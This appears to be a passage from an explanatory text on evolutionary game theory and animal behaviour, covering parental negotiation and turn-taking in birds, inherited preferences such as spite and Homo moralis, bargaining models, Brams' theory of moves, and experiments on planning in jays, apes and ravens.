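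A 2002 experiment on zebra finches came closer than most to measuring how much the young lose when their parents negotiate over care. Fourteen females each raised two chicks alone and, in another brood, four chicks with a male, so that there were always two chicks to a parent. Judging by how much extra food the parents ate, each chick received 25 per cent more from a single mother than from a pair. The difference arose because females gave smaller feeds when a male was present; the males fed the young at least as much as the females did. Single mothers laid lighter clutches the next time because of their extra work. Females later preferred the sons of single mothers to their brothers raised by two parents, although the chicks had grown to the same size.

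If the parents had cooperated fully, the chicks would have received equal amounts in both conditions. The experimenters argued that fixed efforts could not explain the result, even if feeding was less of a burden for females than for males, because females should then have worked harder for the larger brood. They concluded that the parents negotiated. But the experiment varied only whether a male was present, not how hard he worked, so a female that inherited two set levels of effort, one for raising chicks alone and one for raising them with a mate, would have behaved in the same way.

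None of these experiments shows that the rule itself is inherited. Innes Cuthill, one of Harrison's co-authors, said in the University of Bristol's *Battle of the sexes ends in stalemate over bringing up the kids* that the animals probably have innate rules for responding, "perhaps modified through learning". In *Repeatable negotiation rules?*, Baldan, Beccardi and colleagues (2023) looked for lasting differences between individuals by removing the partners of songbirds that were feeding young. Only females responded in a repeatable way. This suggests that females differ from one another in their rules, but it doesn't show that males lack a rule, because they may all have inherited the same one, as nearly all members of a sex did in Zheng and colleagues' simulations.

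### Taking turns at the nest

Rufus Johnstone and colleagues proposed a different rule in 2014, based on which parent visited the nest last rather than on how much each was bringing. After feeding the young, a parent waits until its partner has fed them too before feeding them again. If both do this, neither can leave the work to the other, and in their model the pair provides the amount of care that is best for both. Like tit-for-tat, the rule makes each parent's contribution depend on the other's. The model has another stable outcome, in which one parent stops feeding the young entirely.

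The data on great tits fitted the idea only loosely. A parent that had just visited slowed down by about 25 per cent until its partner came, and 72 per cent of visits alternated. If visits came at random moments, slowing by a quarter would produce only about 57 per cent alternation. Some of the extra alternation may arise because a bird that has just delivered a caterpillar needs time to find another, and its partner is likely to arrive during that time, whether or not either bird is keeping track of visits.

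Johnstone and Savage (2019), in *Conditional Cooperation and Turn-Taking in Parental Care*, tried to explain why turn-taking is imperfect. Strict turn-taking fails as soon as a parent doesn't notice its partner's visit, because each then believes it was the last to feed the young, and both wait. But when they let parents overlook some visits, the model produced ever faster bursts of alternating visits, separated by ever longer gaps. Turn-taking became stable again once they added two realistic details: a chick benefits more from food the longer it has gone without, and a trip is more taxing for a parent the sooner it follows that parent's last one. Under the more forgiving rule that then evolves, a parent slows down after its own visit but does not stop.

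This model could reconcile matching with the experiments on handicapped birds. A parent matches its partner from one visit to the next, because it returns sooner after its partner has visited. But if feeding is harder for one parent and it visits less over the whole period, the other visits more, though not enough to make up the difference. An experimenter who compared daily totals would therefore record partial compensation in birds that were matching each other all day. This does not fully reconcile Zheng and colleagues' result with the experiments, because their birds match hourly totals, and their model could not have produced turn-taking, as its rules ignore the order of visits.

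Turn-taking also allows parents to contribute unequally. When 72 per cent of visits alternate, one parent can still make up to 64 per cent of all visits. *Turn taking is not restricted by task specialisation* found that taking turns did not make the parents' shares more equal.

Researchers still dispute whether birds actively take turns. Johnstone and Savage accept that the alternation in earlier studies could come from environmental changes that affect both parents at once. Holding one parent back for a single trip could test this. A partner that is waiting its turn should make its next visit later than usual. A partner that is responding to hungry chicks should come sooner, and one that is only following the weather and the caterpillar supply should not change its timing.

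## Inherited preferences, bargaining and looking ahead

A parent that waits its turn at the nest needs only a rule about visits. It could instead inherit more general preferences, such as wanting well-fed chicks and disliking exhaustion, and choose each trip to satisfy them. Economists have studied inherited preferences for more than three decades, mostly in people. Alger traces the work to Robert Frank and to a 1992 paper by Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari. In these models, an individual has a preference function, which assigns higher numbers to outcomes it prefers, and it chooses actions that make that number as high as possible. However, its number of offspring depends on its fitness, which the outcomes it prefers may not raise.

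### Spite on a shared lake

Suppose two animals fish in the same small lake. One that puts in effort *x* while the other puts in *y* gains

*x*(12 − *x* − *y*)

units of fitness, so more effort by either animal lowers the return on effort for both. An animal that wants only to raise its own fitness responds to *y* with 6 − *y*/2. Two such animals settle at 4 each and earn 16. No other effort does as well against 4, so 4 is also the ESS.

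Suppose a mutant always puts in 6, and its partner can see this in advance. The partner's best reply is 3, which gives the mutant 18 and the partner 9. The mutant earns more than the residents do with each other, so it spreads. If the partner can't see the commitment and stays at 4, the mutant earns only 12 and dies out.

A preference can have the same effect as a commitment. Suppose a mutant wants the largest possible lead over its partner. The difference between their payoffs is

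(12*x* − *x*²) − (12*y* − *y*²),

which is highest at *x* = 6 whatever the partner does. A partner that knows what this animal wants therefore knows what it will do.

| | Efforts | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both want only their own fitness | 4 and 4 | 16 and 16 |
| One wants the largest lead, and its partner knows | 6 and 3 | 18 and 9 |
| One wants the largest lead, and its partner doesn't know | 6 and 4 | 12 and 8 |
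| Both want the largest lead | 6 and 6 | 0 and 0 |
| Both hold back for the good of the pair | 3 and 3 | 18 and 18 |

Spite this strong cannot take over, because two such animals leave each other nothing. A milder form can. In most models of this type, an individual maximises its own fitness plus *α* times its partner's, so a positive *α* means altruism and a negative one means spite. For games in which fitness is (*m* + *ky*)*x* − *x*², the stable value when partners know each other's preferences is

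*α* = *k*/(2 − *k*).

On the lake *k* is −1, so *α* is −1/3. Everyone then puts in 4.5 and earns 13.5, less than the 16 they would earn if nobody were spiteful. But a mutant that cared only about its own fitness would earn even less, 12.96, because its partner could see that it would give way and would raise its own effort to 4.8.

The stable *α* becomes positive when effort by one animal makes effort by the other more worthwhile. If two hunters each earn *x*(12 − *x* + *y*/2), animals that want only their own fitness put in 8 each and earn 64. The stable *α* is 1/3, and altruists of that degree put in 9 each and earn 67.5. An animal that is visibly willing to work hard encourages its partner to work hard too. Alger and Jörgen Weibull showed that, in a wide class of games, known preferences evolve towards spite where one animal's effort discourages the other's, and towards altruism where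 it encourages it.

None of this seems far from the negotiating parents. An animal on the lake with weight *α* responds to its partner by the rule

*x* = 6 − (1 + *α*)*y*/2,

which is a straight-line response rule like theirs, except that selection can change its slope but not its starting point. Alger argues that inheriting preferences is nevertheless different, because they also guide behaviour in situations that are completely new. Suppose the fish multiply and the payoff becomes *x*(18 − *x* − *y*). Animals that inherited an effort of 4 will continue with 4 until selection changes it, and so will animals that inherited the response rule 6 − *y*/2. Animals that want fitness, and can work out how to get it, will move to 6 within their own lifetimes.

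### Hidden preferences and meeting one's own type

Spite and altruism evolve in these examples only because partners respond to them. When no one can tell what a partner wants, a mutant cannot change the behaviour of the particular resident it meets. Alger and Weibull proved that, in a large population with random meetings, a preference for one's own fitness is then stable against any preference that leads to different behaviour. The proof covers games with several equilibria and places few restrictions on what animals might want. On the lake, everyone puts in an effort of 4, as an ESS model of inherited efforts predicts.

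Biologists can therefore ignore preferences most safely when animals meet as strangers. Neighbours and mates can learn from each other's past behaviour what to expect, although an animal that gains by seeming spiteful may also gain by bluffing. Relatives have particularly good opportunities to learn, and, unlike strangers, some of them are likely to share an animal's rare inherited preference.

Let *r* be the probability that a rare mutant's partner is a mutant of the same kind. On the lake, a mutant that puts in *z* among residents that put in *x* earns on average

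(1 − *r*)*z*(12 − *z* − *x*) + *rz*(12 − 2*z*).

No mutant can improve on the residents when *x* = 12/(3 + *r*). With *r* = 0, this gives the familiar 4. With *r* = ½, the value for full siblings in simple models, *x* is about 3.43 and everyone earns 17.6. A greedy mutant now gains less because half the time it meets another mutant that is just as greedy.

Alger and Weibull asked which hidden preference would produce this behaviour, and the mathematics led them to one that they named *Homo moralis*. Such an individual maximises

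(1 − *κ*) × (its fitness as things are) + *κ* × (its fitness if its partner acted as it does),

and the stable degree of morality, *κ*, is equal to *r*. It behaves as if it partly asked what would happen if everyone did the same, as Kant recommended.

On the lake, an altruist that gives its partner's fitness a weight of *r* chooses the same effort as *Homo moralis*, but the two can choose differently in a stag hunt. Suppose a hunter alone can catch a hare worth 1, two together can catch a stag worth 3 to each, and *r* is ½. If everyone else hunts hares, an altruist has no reason to try for a stag, since its partner won't help and would catch a hare anyway. *Homo moralis* gives equal weight to failing alone (worth 0) and succeeding together (worth 3), so it prefers the stag. Selection also favours the stag here, because rare stag hunters are paired with each other half the time and average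 1.5, while hare hunters earn 1.

When relatives also know each other's preferences, the two effects combine. The stable degree of altruism is above *r* when one relative's effort encourages the other's, and below *r* when it discourages the other's. Alger suggests that families may therefore have become more generous in regions where people hunted whales together than in farming societies. This prediction is about people, and culture could produce the same difference. Preferences are even harder to measure in other animals, because an observer sees only what the animal does.

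### The cost of working things out

These models limit the types of individual that can evolve. Every individual has some preference and plays the best response to its partner, so none can ignore what its partner wants. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* adds individuals that inherit a fixed action, which makes the earlier results less robust.

In the population of mildly spiteful animals that put in 4.5, a mutant that always puts in 4.5, whatever its partner does, earns 13.5 like everyone else. It can become more common by drift, as unconditional cooperators can among tit-for-tat players. But it does not punish a partner that puts in less. An animal that wants only its own fitness puts in 3.75 against such a mutant and earns 14.06, so it gains from the mutants although it loses to the spiteful residents. With both kinds of inheritance available,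 games like this one have several neutrally stable strategies and no ESS.

Thinking also uses time and energy. If working out a best response lowers fitness by any amount, always putting in 4 becomes the only ESS. Two animals that do so earn 16 each. A deliberating mutant also puts in 4 against them, but it earns 16 minus the fitness it loses by deliberating. A visibly spiteful mutant gains nothing from being visible, because its partner puts in 4 regardless. So in a single game, selection favors an inherited strategy, as in the original ESS models.

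However, animals play many games in their lives, and inheriting a separate action for each may also reduce fitness, since the animal must store them all and recognise which applies. Suppose, for illustration, that deliberation reduces fitness by 1 however many games there are, that each stored action reduces it by 0.2, and that the animal otherwise does equally well either way. Stored actions then reduce fitness by only 0.6 with three games but by 2 with ten, so deliberation is better with ten. A general preference might therefore evolve even though it loses in every game considered alone.

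The simulations behind this argument used only two games, and varied how strongly one player's action helped or harmed the other in each. A single fixed action did well enough in both games when they were alike. But when the games differed enough, and each additional stored action carried a large enough penalty, most populations evolved to deliberate, with one degree of altruism or spite for both games. A minority of strongly harmful encounters could make them spiteful in both. An animal may therefore be spiteful in a game where spite does it no good, because the same preference helps it in another. The penalties had to be large, which by the paper's own account may look unrealistic, and nobody has measured them in an animal.

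An older argument that evolution should lead to efficient behaviour also depends on whether recognising its own kind reduces an animal's payoff. Suppose everyone puts in 4 and a mutant can recognise other mutants. It puts in 4 against residents and earns 16, as they do, but puts in 3 against other mutants, so that both earn 18. Theorists call this the secret handshake, and a mutant that could do it without any loss would spread. If recognition reduces its payoff even slightly, the mutant earns less than 16 while it is rare and dies out, unless mutants meet each other often enough to make up the loss.

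### Bargaining within a lifetime

Two animals on the lake could avoid all this if they could agree to put in 3 each. Joan Roughgarden, Meeko Oishi and Erol Akçay proposed that animals do reach such arrangements. In *Reproductive Social Behavior* (2006), they argued that biologists should replace Darwin's theory of sexual selection, with its eager males and "coy" females, with a theory in which mates exchange direct benefits such as food, protection and help with the young. They took the mathematics from cooperative game theory, which economists use to study bargaining and side payments (something one party gives the other to make a deal acceptable).

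John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem is the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallback payoffs, which are what each would get if they failed to agree. If two animals on the lake would otherwise earn 16 each, the solution is an effort of 3 each, and both gain 2. Suppose instead that one is known to be committed to an effort of 6 if they fail to agree, so that its fallback payoff is 18 and the other's is 9. The best total for the pair is 36, which leaves a gain of 9 to divide. They split this gain equally, so the animal with the better fallback ends up with more. It gets 22.5 from an effort of 3.75, and the other gets 13.5 from an effort of 2.25.

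But neither animal has a reason to keep the bargain. If one puts in 3, the other does best to put in 4.5, which earns it 20.25 and leaves its partner with 13.5. Selection would favour animals that broke agreements unless their partners could detect this and respond. In *Two-tier modeling of social behavior* (2007), Roughgarden placed the bargaining inside an evolutionary model, in which animals settle their behaviour during their lives and selection acts on the results between generations. She reported that the social system evolves as an ESS whether or not the individual strategies within it are ESSs. But a stable system still needs a way to stop its members from cheating.

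The reaction in 2006 was mostly about sexual selection. *Science* published critical letters that May, and many biologists objected that current theory does not depend on Darwin's picture of coy females and already allows females to choose mates for the help they provide. Shuker (2010), who defended sexual selection, recalled that the paper had bluntly declared it wrong. Roughgarden and Akçay (2009) continued to defend their alternative. The dispute over sexual selection is separate from the dispute over bargaining. Females could choose mates for their bright feathers and still bargain with them over who feeds the chicks, so evidence for sexual selection does not show that mates never bargain.

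A model that Akçay and colleagues published in 2009 dealt more directly with cheating, because it let the motive for bargaining evolve. As Alger describes it, an animal that gives *x* and receives *y* has fitness

√*y* − *x*².

Each animal tries to maximise its own fitness multiplied by its partner's fitness raised to the power *β*, rather than its own fitness alone. The two adjust what they give until neither wants to change. With *β* = 0, an animal cares only about itself and gives nothing. With *β* = 1, it tries to maximise the product of the two fitnesses, which is Nash's bargaining solution when both would get nothing if they failed to agree.

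By these formulas, selection supports the bargain only partly. Two animals with *β* = 1 would give about 0.40 each and have a fitness of 0.47, the best that an equal pair can do. But a slightly more selfish mutant would give less and lose little, because its partner would reduce its gift by less than half as much. The stable value of *β* is about 0.32, at which each animal gives 0.19 and has a fitness of 0.40, compared with zero for two selfish animals.

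Some regard for the partner survives because it makes an animal respond to what its partner gives. An animal that cares about the product gives more when its partner does, because it then has more to spare and its partner is in greater need. A generous animal therefore gets back part of what it gives. This works only if partners can adjust to each other before the final payoffs, as on the lake. If they had to choose once, without knowing anything about each other, a mutant that gave nothing would always do best.

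The answer also depends on the choice of preference function, and Alger considers it an open question how far such results extend to other functions. Akcay, Roughgarden and colleagues later pointed out that most models take the order of moves and the available responses as given, although selection may shape these too. For example, two birds can bargain only if one can see the other's contribution and leave if it is too small. Biologists have hardly begun to study how such arrangements evolve.

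### Thinking several moves ahead

Bargaining animals adjust to what their partners are doing. A more far-sighted animal would consider how its partner would respond to a move, how it would respond in turn, and so on. Steven Brams and Donald Wittman proposed an equilibrium for players who look ahead like this in 1981, and Brams developed it in his 1994 book *Theory of Moves*. The theory is about people. Brams and Ismail (2019) apply it to nuclear weapons in *Farsightedness in Games*, and a textbook chapter also titled *Theory of Moves* applies it to Samson and Delilah.

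The players begin in some outcome instead of choosing strategies from scratch. Either may switch strategies, the other may then switch in reply, and they alternate until the player whose turn it is prefers to stop. Only the final outcome counts. A player won't start a series of moves that would leave it worse off or bring it back to where it began. An outcome that such players would stay in, or move to from another outcome, is a nonmyopic equilibrium.

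Chicken is the human counterpart of Hawk–Dove. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses face, but if neither swerves they crash. Brams (2001) describes it in *Game theory and the Cuban missile crisis* as the usual model for opponents on a collision course. Swerving corresponds to Dove and driving on to Hawk. The table ranks the outcomes for the player on the left from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

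| | against a Hawk | against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1 | 4 |
| Dove | 2 | 3 |

Suppose that Ann and Bob are both playing Dove, and Ann considers switching to Hawk. If she does, Bob could switch to Hawk too, Ann could go back to Dove, and Bob could then do the same. Ann has to work backwards from the end of this series:

1. Bob would not make the last switch, because he would be a Hawk facing a Dove, his best outcome.
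2. With both playing Hawk, Ann would therefore back down, since 2 is better than 1.
3. Bob, knowing this, would answer her first move by playing Hawk, which would take him from 2 to 4.
4. Ann's move would thus leave her with 2. She already has 3, so she stays where she is.

The same reasoning holds Bob back, and two far-sighted players who begin as Doves remain Doves, although this is not a Nash equilibrium.

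Other starting points lead to different outcomes. If both are playing Hawk, each wants the other to back down first, much as in the war of attrition. If Ann is a Hawk and Bob a Dove, Bob should switch to Hawk, expecting her to retreat. Ann should switch to Dove before he does, if she is quick enough. According to the textbook chapter, players may reach a nonmyopic equilibrium and then have a reason to leave it, so "equilibrium" has a weaker meaning here than in the rest of game theory.

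With the earlier values of 4 for the prize and 10 for an injury, animals at the ESS fight in 16 per cent of their encounters and average 1.2, whereas far-sighted players who start peacefully never fight and get 2 each. The ESS depends on the size of the prize relative to the injury, while Brams uses only the ranking of outcomes and so leaves out mixed strategies. Brams and Ismail also consider mixed strategies hard to interpret, but this is less of a problem in biology, because a population can contain both aggressive and peaceful animals.

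Selection may not favour such foresight. Suppose that all the residents reason like Ann and Bob, and a mutant always plays Hawk. A resident answers it with Hawk, expecting it to retreat. It doesn't, so both fight and average −3, and the mutant does worse than the residents. But a mutant that always plays Dove gets 2 against the residents, as they do against each other, provided they expect it to fight back if attacked. The far-sighted animal is in the same position as Retaliator was with Mouse, and once Doves exceed five sevenths of the population, a Hawk can invade. An animal that inherited the rule "attack only if attacked" would behave the same way in all these encounters without reasoning, and it would replace the reasoners if reasoning lowered fitness at all.

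The assumption that only the final outcome matters is also doubtful for dangerous fights. Bob attacks because he expects Ann to retreat before any harm is done, but a snake that has been bitten can't return to the earlier position. Brams and Ismail recognise this problem in their main case, since a nuclear war would probably prevent further moves. The theory is better suited to threats and displays, where an animal can escalate and withdraw several times before anyone is hurt.

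In a laboratory game of this type, pairs of rhesus macaques and pairs of capuchin monkeys often settled on one of the two unequal outcomes, with one animal in the better role. Only people used both outcomes. The monkeys' result is a Nash equilibrium, and a pair could reach it by trial and error, as the two pigs did with their lever.

### Evidence that animals plan

Some animals prepare for needs they don't yet have. In 2007 Caroline Raby and colleagues reported an experiment with western scrub-jays, which store food. The birds spent some mornings in a compartment where they got breakfast and others in a compartment where they got none. One evening, the experimenters gave them pine nuts that they could store in either compartment. The birds stored about three times as many in the one without breakfast. In a second test, each compartment offered a different food in the morning, and the birds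 tended to store in each compartment the food they wouldn't be given there.

A simpler rule could explain the first result. A bird that associates a place with hunger may store food there without imagining the next morning. This rule doesn't explain the second result, because the birds got breakfast in both compartments. An inherited tendency to spread each kind of food over several places might explain it. A bird could follow either rule without representing a future event, and both rules would be useful to a species that relies on food it has stored.

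Great apes and ravens have passed tests in which they had to choose or keep an object for later use. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call found that bonobos and orangutans would take a suitable tool away and bring it back hours later, when they could use it to get food. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens chose a tool, or a token they could exchange for food, up to 17 hours before they needed it. The ravens often chose the tool or token over a small piece of food they could have had immediately, which is surprising given how impatient the blue jays were.

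Johan Lind showed in 2018 that a simulated animal could make similar choices by associative learning alone. If using a tool has repeatedly led to food, the tool itself becomes rewarding, and the animal picks it up for the same reason it would pick up food, without needing to think about the future. This explanation is hard to exclude because apes and ravens had usually learned the tool's value before the test. Lind's result also shows that a learning rule based only on past rewards can produce far-sighted behaviour if the animal has had the right experience.

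Ann has to predict an opponent's reply, which a jay doesn't have to do when it stores food for breakfast. The closest evidence for this kind of planning again comes from scrub-jays. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton found in 2001 that jays which had been watched while storing food later moved it to new places when they were alone. Only birds that had themselves stolen from others did this, as if they were using their own experience to anticipate a thief. Elske van der Vaart and colleagues replied in 2012 with a simulation in which stress made birds move their stores. It reproduced much of the jays' behaviour in related experiments, although the simulated birds had no idea of what a rival knew or would do.

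The touch-screen experiments with chimpanzees don't settle whether animals look ahead either, since the chimpanzees may only have been adjusting to each other's recent choices. A better test would use a game whose individual moves the animals already know and change only what happens several moves later. An animal that looks ahead should alter its first move the first time it plays the new version, while one that learns from rewards should do so only after playing it through, probably more than once.
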